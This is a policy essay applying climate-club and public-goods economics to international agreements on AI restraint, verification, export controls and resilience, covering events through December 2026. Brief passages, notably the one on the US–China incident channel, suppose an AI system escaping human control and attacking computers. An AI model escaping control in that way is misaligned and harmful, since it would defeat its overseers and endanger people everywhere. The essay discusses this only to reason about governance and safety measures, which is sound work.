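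Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club don't retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to prohibit retaliation. If they did retaliate, a small club would suffer most, since most of its trade would be with outsiders. He also accepts that poor countries might need an exemption, and that the danger to the trading system is serious. Governments could come to use "climate" tariffs to protect their own industries.

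Members would also have to agree on the carbon price. The Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* points out that the right price depends on how much one values future damage, which is a subjective choice. In Nordhaus's model, with a social cost of carbon of $25 a tonne, South Africa would prefer a target price of $9 and the Middle East one of $40, but every region would prefer a weak club to none. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes that members commit to cuts in total emissions instead, so they need not compare one country's carbon tax with another's regulations. They would then have to agree on who cuts how much, which was the hard part of the Kyoto Protocol.

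### Minimum standards and joint projects

Penalties are less useful for weakest-link goods, because the weakest country may be unable to do more. In the earlier example, five countries contribute 10, 8, 8, 6 and 1, so the supply is 1. A minimum standard of 6 would raise the supply to 6, but only if the last country could find another 5 units. The three strongest countries contribute a total of 8 units above that standard, which add nothing to the supply. If effort can be transferred, they could give 5 of those units to the weakest country, and everyone would be better protected without any increase in total effort.

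The Montreal Protocol combined its trade rules with help of this kind. Developing countries got ten more years to phase out CFCs, and a fund financed by richer members paid their additional costs. OECD researchers list this funding among the treaty's main innovations, along with its compliance procedures and its method for tightening controls over time. Because paying a government for being weak can give it a reason to stay weak, donors usually release the money as the work gets done.

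With a best-shot good, the parties need to pay for one strong attempt and share the result. Suppose a research project costs 100 and its result is worth 30 to each of five countries. None would pay for it alone, but if each pays 20, each gains 10. They can keep any country from waiting for the others to pay by agreeing that no pledge takes effect until all five have pledged.

If the result were worth 120 to one country, that country would pay for the project without a treaty. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply parts of AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. The agreement would then only have to cover sharing, which rivals in AI are likely to resist.

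### Bargaining over AI restraint

AI restraint requires agreement among fewer parties than emissions cuts do. A handful of companies build frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. These companies depend on inputs that other countries can withhold. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A club of countries could sell chips, cloud computing and access to the best models only to countries that accepted limits on AI development, much as members of the Montreal Protocol traded CFCs only with one another.

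The United States already withholds chips, but not as a club would. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

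Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to limit what it builds, because doing so wouldn't get it the chips. A penalty makes joining an agreement more attractive only if joining ends the penalty. Export bans also cost the seller money, unlike Nordhaus's tariffs, and give the buyer a reason to make its own chips. A country with its own chip industry will have much less to fear from exclusion, so the threat may work only for a limited time.

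Withholding chips is therefore most useful against countries that might otherwise host developers who want to avoid the rules. Blomquist and colleagues call such moves "regulatory flight". The United States and China are less vulnerable to exclusion, so each would need a better reason to accept limits, most obviously that the other would accept them too.

An international agreement on AI requires each party to check what the other is doing. Satellite images can show a large data centre's cooling equipment and power supply, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with access to the chips' records could learn more, but they might also learn trade or military secrets. And a developer might make an existing model much more capable with a better technique that requires little extra use of chips.

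The more a state could gain by cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. Suppose a state gains 10 by breaking an agreement if nobody notices in time, and loses 5 if the others notice early and resume their own work. The chance of early detection must then be above two thirds for cheating to bring a loss on average. If a secret lead were worth 45 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above 90%. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because discovering the breach after the cheat has gained a decisive lead doesn't help the other states.

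Falling costs create a different problem, because the parties that matter may change within four years. By then, the $100 million capability in the earlier example costs $1 million, and an agreement among a few companies would no longer control it. Members could extend the rules to more and smaller data centres each year, which would make inspections increasingly expensive and intrusive, or they could accept that the agreement only delays the capability's spread and use the time to build defences. Covering only the most advanced systems would keep inspections manageable, but criminals could still obtain older capabilities.

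### Commitments that depend on others

A *conditional commitment* binds a party only while named others accept the same obligation. For example, the United States might promise not to train models above an agreed size as long as China made the same promise and admitted inspectors. Neither country would have to limit its training first and risk falling behind.

In climate policy, the difficulty is convincing each country that the others will abandon the treaty if it leaves. In the ten-country example, nine countries would do better to keep their treaty than to abandon it if the tenth left, so the tenth could leave and expect them to keep it.

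Rivalry makes AI restraint difficult in other ways, but it helps here. If China resumed training, the United States would probably want to resume too, because holding back alone would leave it exposed. This makes its threat to stop cooperating believable. The threat works best with two or three parties that can each match the others. If one is far ahead, it may lose little when a weaker one drops out, so the weaker one may be able to free ride.

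For a conditional commitment to work, each party must be able to observe:

- whether the others have accepted the obligation and are complying with it,
- whether they have broken it, soon enough to respond, and
- what exactly counts as a breach, so that a routine software update doesn't end the agreement by mistake.

Some kinds of restraint meet these conditions much better than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, and governments can count large shipments of chips. It's much harder to see whether a company is using an unreleased model to improve the next one. Two states that don't trust each other might therefore begin with limits on releases and new data centres, even if they worry more about what happens inside existing ones. Such an agreement could also do harm by shifting competition to work that is harder to monitor.

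The parties also have to decide which states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments adopted in 1996, can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Several haven't, including the United States and China, and any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect. An AI agreement that required ratification by 44 named states would probably be blocked in the same way. If it named only the United States and China, a company could move its most dangerous work to a third country, unless both used their control of chips to prevent that.

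Companies could make conditional commitments too, and Dario Amodei's proposal for an industry-wide pace is similar. But companies that agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against companies citing safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. Developers would probably need a government's permission to make binding promises to one another.

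### Whether to seek a broad treaty

The case for a treaty open to all countries is strongest for AI models that could cause a pandemic or escape human control. Everyone is exposed to those dangers, and as costs fall, many more countries will be able to build such models. It is easier to persuade a country to forgo a capability it does not yet have. A country that had no part in writing the rules may also see them as an attempt to hold it back, and may host developers who dislike them.

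A treaty could be easier to sustain if governments knew of a threshold beyond which disaster was nearly certain. Nordhaus notes that if climate damage had such a threshold, an agreement might survive any single country's temptation to leave, because leaving would bring the catastrophe on that country too. The agreement might not survive several countries leaving or joining at once. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be for AI, and a government that doubts it exists won't feel bound by it.

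The Paris Agreement, which let each country choose its own contribution, is a warning that broad participation can come with weak commitments. An AI treaty designed the same way might attract nearly every country but only record what developers already intended to do. It would probably take years to negotiate, and the technology would change in that time. Limits strict enough to be effective could also keep useful medicines and other benefits from people, and a treaty might protect today's leading companies from new competitors without making anybody much safer.

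The United States, the leading AI power, also opposes an international agreement. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Trump believes that limits would harm Americans more than help them, he isn't free riding, and neither penalties nor inspectors would address the disagreement, though evidence about the danger might. Trump presumably also wants China to be careful, so he has something to bargain for.

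Blomquist and colleagues describe a slower route. Nuclear and aviation safety began with national rules, often made after accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, and countries later turned those rules into international standards. National rules for AI could likewise come first and give negotiators tested rules to build on. But this route relies on learning from accidents small enough to survive, so it suits risks such as faulty medical software much better than risks such as engineered pandemics.

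A narrow agreement among the few states with frontier developers looks more promising than a broad treaty on restraint, at least at first. Other countries could join later, and access to chips would give them a reason to. A broad agreement makes more sense for measures that fail if any country ignores them, including several resilience measures.

### What resilience requires from other countries

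Countries can do much of the work of AI resilience alone, but some measures need common rules, shared money or access to what others have:

| Measure | What countries need from one another |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | A common minimum standard, and a way to share refused orders |
| Arresting criminals who use AI | Extradition and help with evidence |
| Incident reporting | A common format, and agreement on who may read the reports |
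| Disease surveillance | Money for laboratories in poor countries, and a rule that everyone shares findings |
| Repairs to open-source software | Joint funding, unless one country pays for them all |
| AI models for defence | Access on fair terms |
| Hospital backups, retraining and national grid repair | Nothing, except perhaps aid |

A common rule is easier to enforce if most customers are in countries that have joined the agreement. Governments could require laboratories that get public money to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. A supplier that refused to screen would then lose most of its legitimate customers, as a CFC maker outside the Montreal Protocol did. The supplier might stay in business by serving a few careless or criminal buyers, so member countries would also need to press its home country to regulate or close it.

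Countries can fund open-source software without waiting for a treaty. Germany has paid to maintain widely used open-source programs since 2022, and other countries benefit without contributing. This is a modest form of free riding, because the work costs a rich country very little compared with what insecure software could cost its own economy. The same may be true of funding some disease surveillance abroad.

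Adding hospital backups and retraining to an international agreement could make the agreement harder to reach. But if an AI model released abroad harms a poor country, that country may still have a claim to help with these measures. The claim would rest on responsibility for the harm, as some claims to adaptation finance do.

### What other states can ask for and offer

Most countries build no frontier AI and so have no frontier development to restrain. They can still ask for early warning of dangerous capabilities, access to models for defence, and tests that reflect their own languages and institutions. Perhaps most importantly, they can ask developers to judge a release by how well hospitals in these countries, not just American ones, could cope with it.

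They also have more to offer than one might expect. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips. Malaysia and Brazil host data centres, so the American rule of November applies to them. Other countries have minerals, cheap electricity, large markets or information about new diseases. Indonesia used disease information as leverage in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples from the World Health Organization because the resulting vaccines would probably go to richer countries. Four years later, governments agreed on a framework under which companies that use such samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return. A group of countries could similarly offer to report AI incidents in exchange for help dealing with them.

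The 1992 UN climate convention divides duties between countries according to the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*. All countries share the problem, but the effort each owes depends on how much it contributed to the problem and how much it can afford. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for developed countries. In 1997, before the protocol was adopted, the United States Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries.

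Nordhaus objects that setting a different target for each country invites endless bargaining. Suppose cooperation among three countries is worth 300, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. Starting from an equal split, two could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them 120, and any later division could be overturned in the same way. He therefore prefers the same carbon price for every country except the poorest, which would be exempt until they reach middle income.

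The harm from exempting a country depends on the kind of public good. A poor country with low emissions does little damage by delaying its cuts, because it adds little to the global total. Exempting the same country from screening DNA orders could give attackers anywhere a supplier. For weakest-link measures such as screening, all countries need to meet the same standard, and their duties should differ in who pays. For restraint in AI development, it makes more sense to base duties on what a country's developers can build than on its income. Otherwise, China's claim to be a developing country could exempt some of the most capable developers in the world.

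Blomquist and colleagues report a more basic objection, that the phrase "global public good" may blur responsibility. People now commonly say that leading AI companies and their host states should make their systems safe. If safety becomes a good that all of humanity must provide together, those companies may find it easier to treat their own duties as everybody's. Blomquist and colleagues also cite critics who compare this to climate agreements that impose uniform duties on countries that contributed unequally to the problem.

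The objection is right about the language but doesn't count against the economics. A chemical plant that stops poisoning a river provides a public good to everyone downstream, and most people would still say the plant should bear the cost. Calling restraint a global public good explains why a developer may do too little of it, but doesn't show that Kenya owes the developer anything for doing more. Developing countries also worry that safety rules could slow their access to useful AI, which Blomquist and colleagues compare to their fear that emissions limits would hold back industrialisation. Money and access to models could address part of that worry, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for CFCs.

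### Arrangements in place by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has promised to build less AI. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a regular dialogue would meet by November. The dialogue's aims include sharing best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

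AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This form of mutual restraint is very hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

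The planned incident channel requires much less than restraint does, so it should be easier to keep. If an AI system escapes and begins attacking computers everywhere, both countries gain from a quick warning. But a government may be slower to report an incident that reveals a weakness or a secret project. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would make the channel more useful and give both countries practice for defining a breach in any later agreement on restraint.

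The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September, covers how developers control their systems. Baker Botts describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that can require fixes. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text fits on one page. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

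The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

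The accord is a weak instrument for restraint. It doesn't limit what the companies build or penalise those that stay out, and it includes no Chinese developer. It also doesn't make one company's promise conditional on another's. Its auditors could still be useful, because outside checks on a company's controls are a step towards the checks that a conditional commitment would need. The FTC might also give the promises some legal force, since American law lets it act against companies that deceive the public, and it is already investigating several AI developers. But that would depend on exactly what the companies had promised and whether the FTC chose to pursue them.

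The European Union has much stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so the EU can use access to its market much as a climate club would use tariffs.

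That leverage has limits. A developer that finds the rules too strict can keep a model out of Europe. This protects Europeans from some uses of the model but not from a pandemic that begins elsewhere. The Act also exempts military systems and models that companies use only for research before release, so it can't prevent a secret race. Its penalties work best on companies that expect to earn more in Europe than compliance costs them. The EU could increase the pressure by acting together with other large markets, though it would risk American retaliation.

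Government institutes that test AI models supply something closer to a best-shot good. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to develop tests and compare results. All of them can use one institute's method for detecting whether a model can help build a weapon, and members without frontier developers can learn from those that have them. The network can't order a company to change a model, and China wasn't a founding member. The US–China dialogue also aims to share testing practices, so it could partly make up for China's absence. But testing methods can reveal what a model can do, so the two governments may share only the ones they consider harmless.
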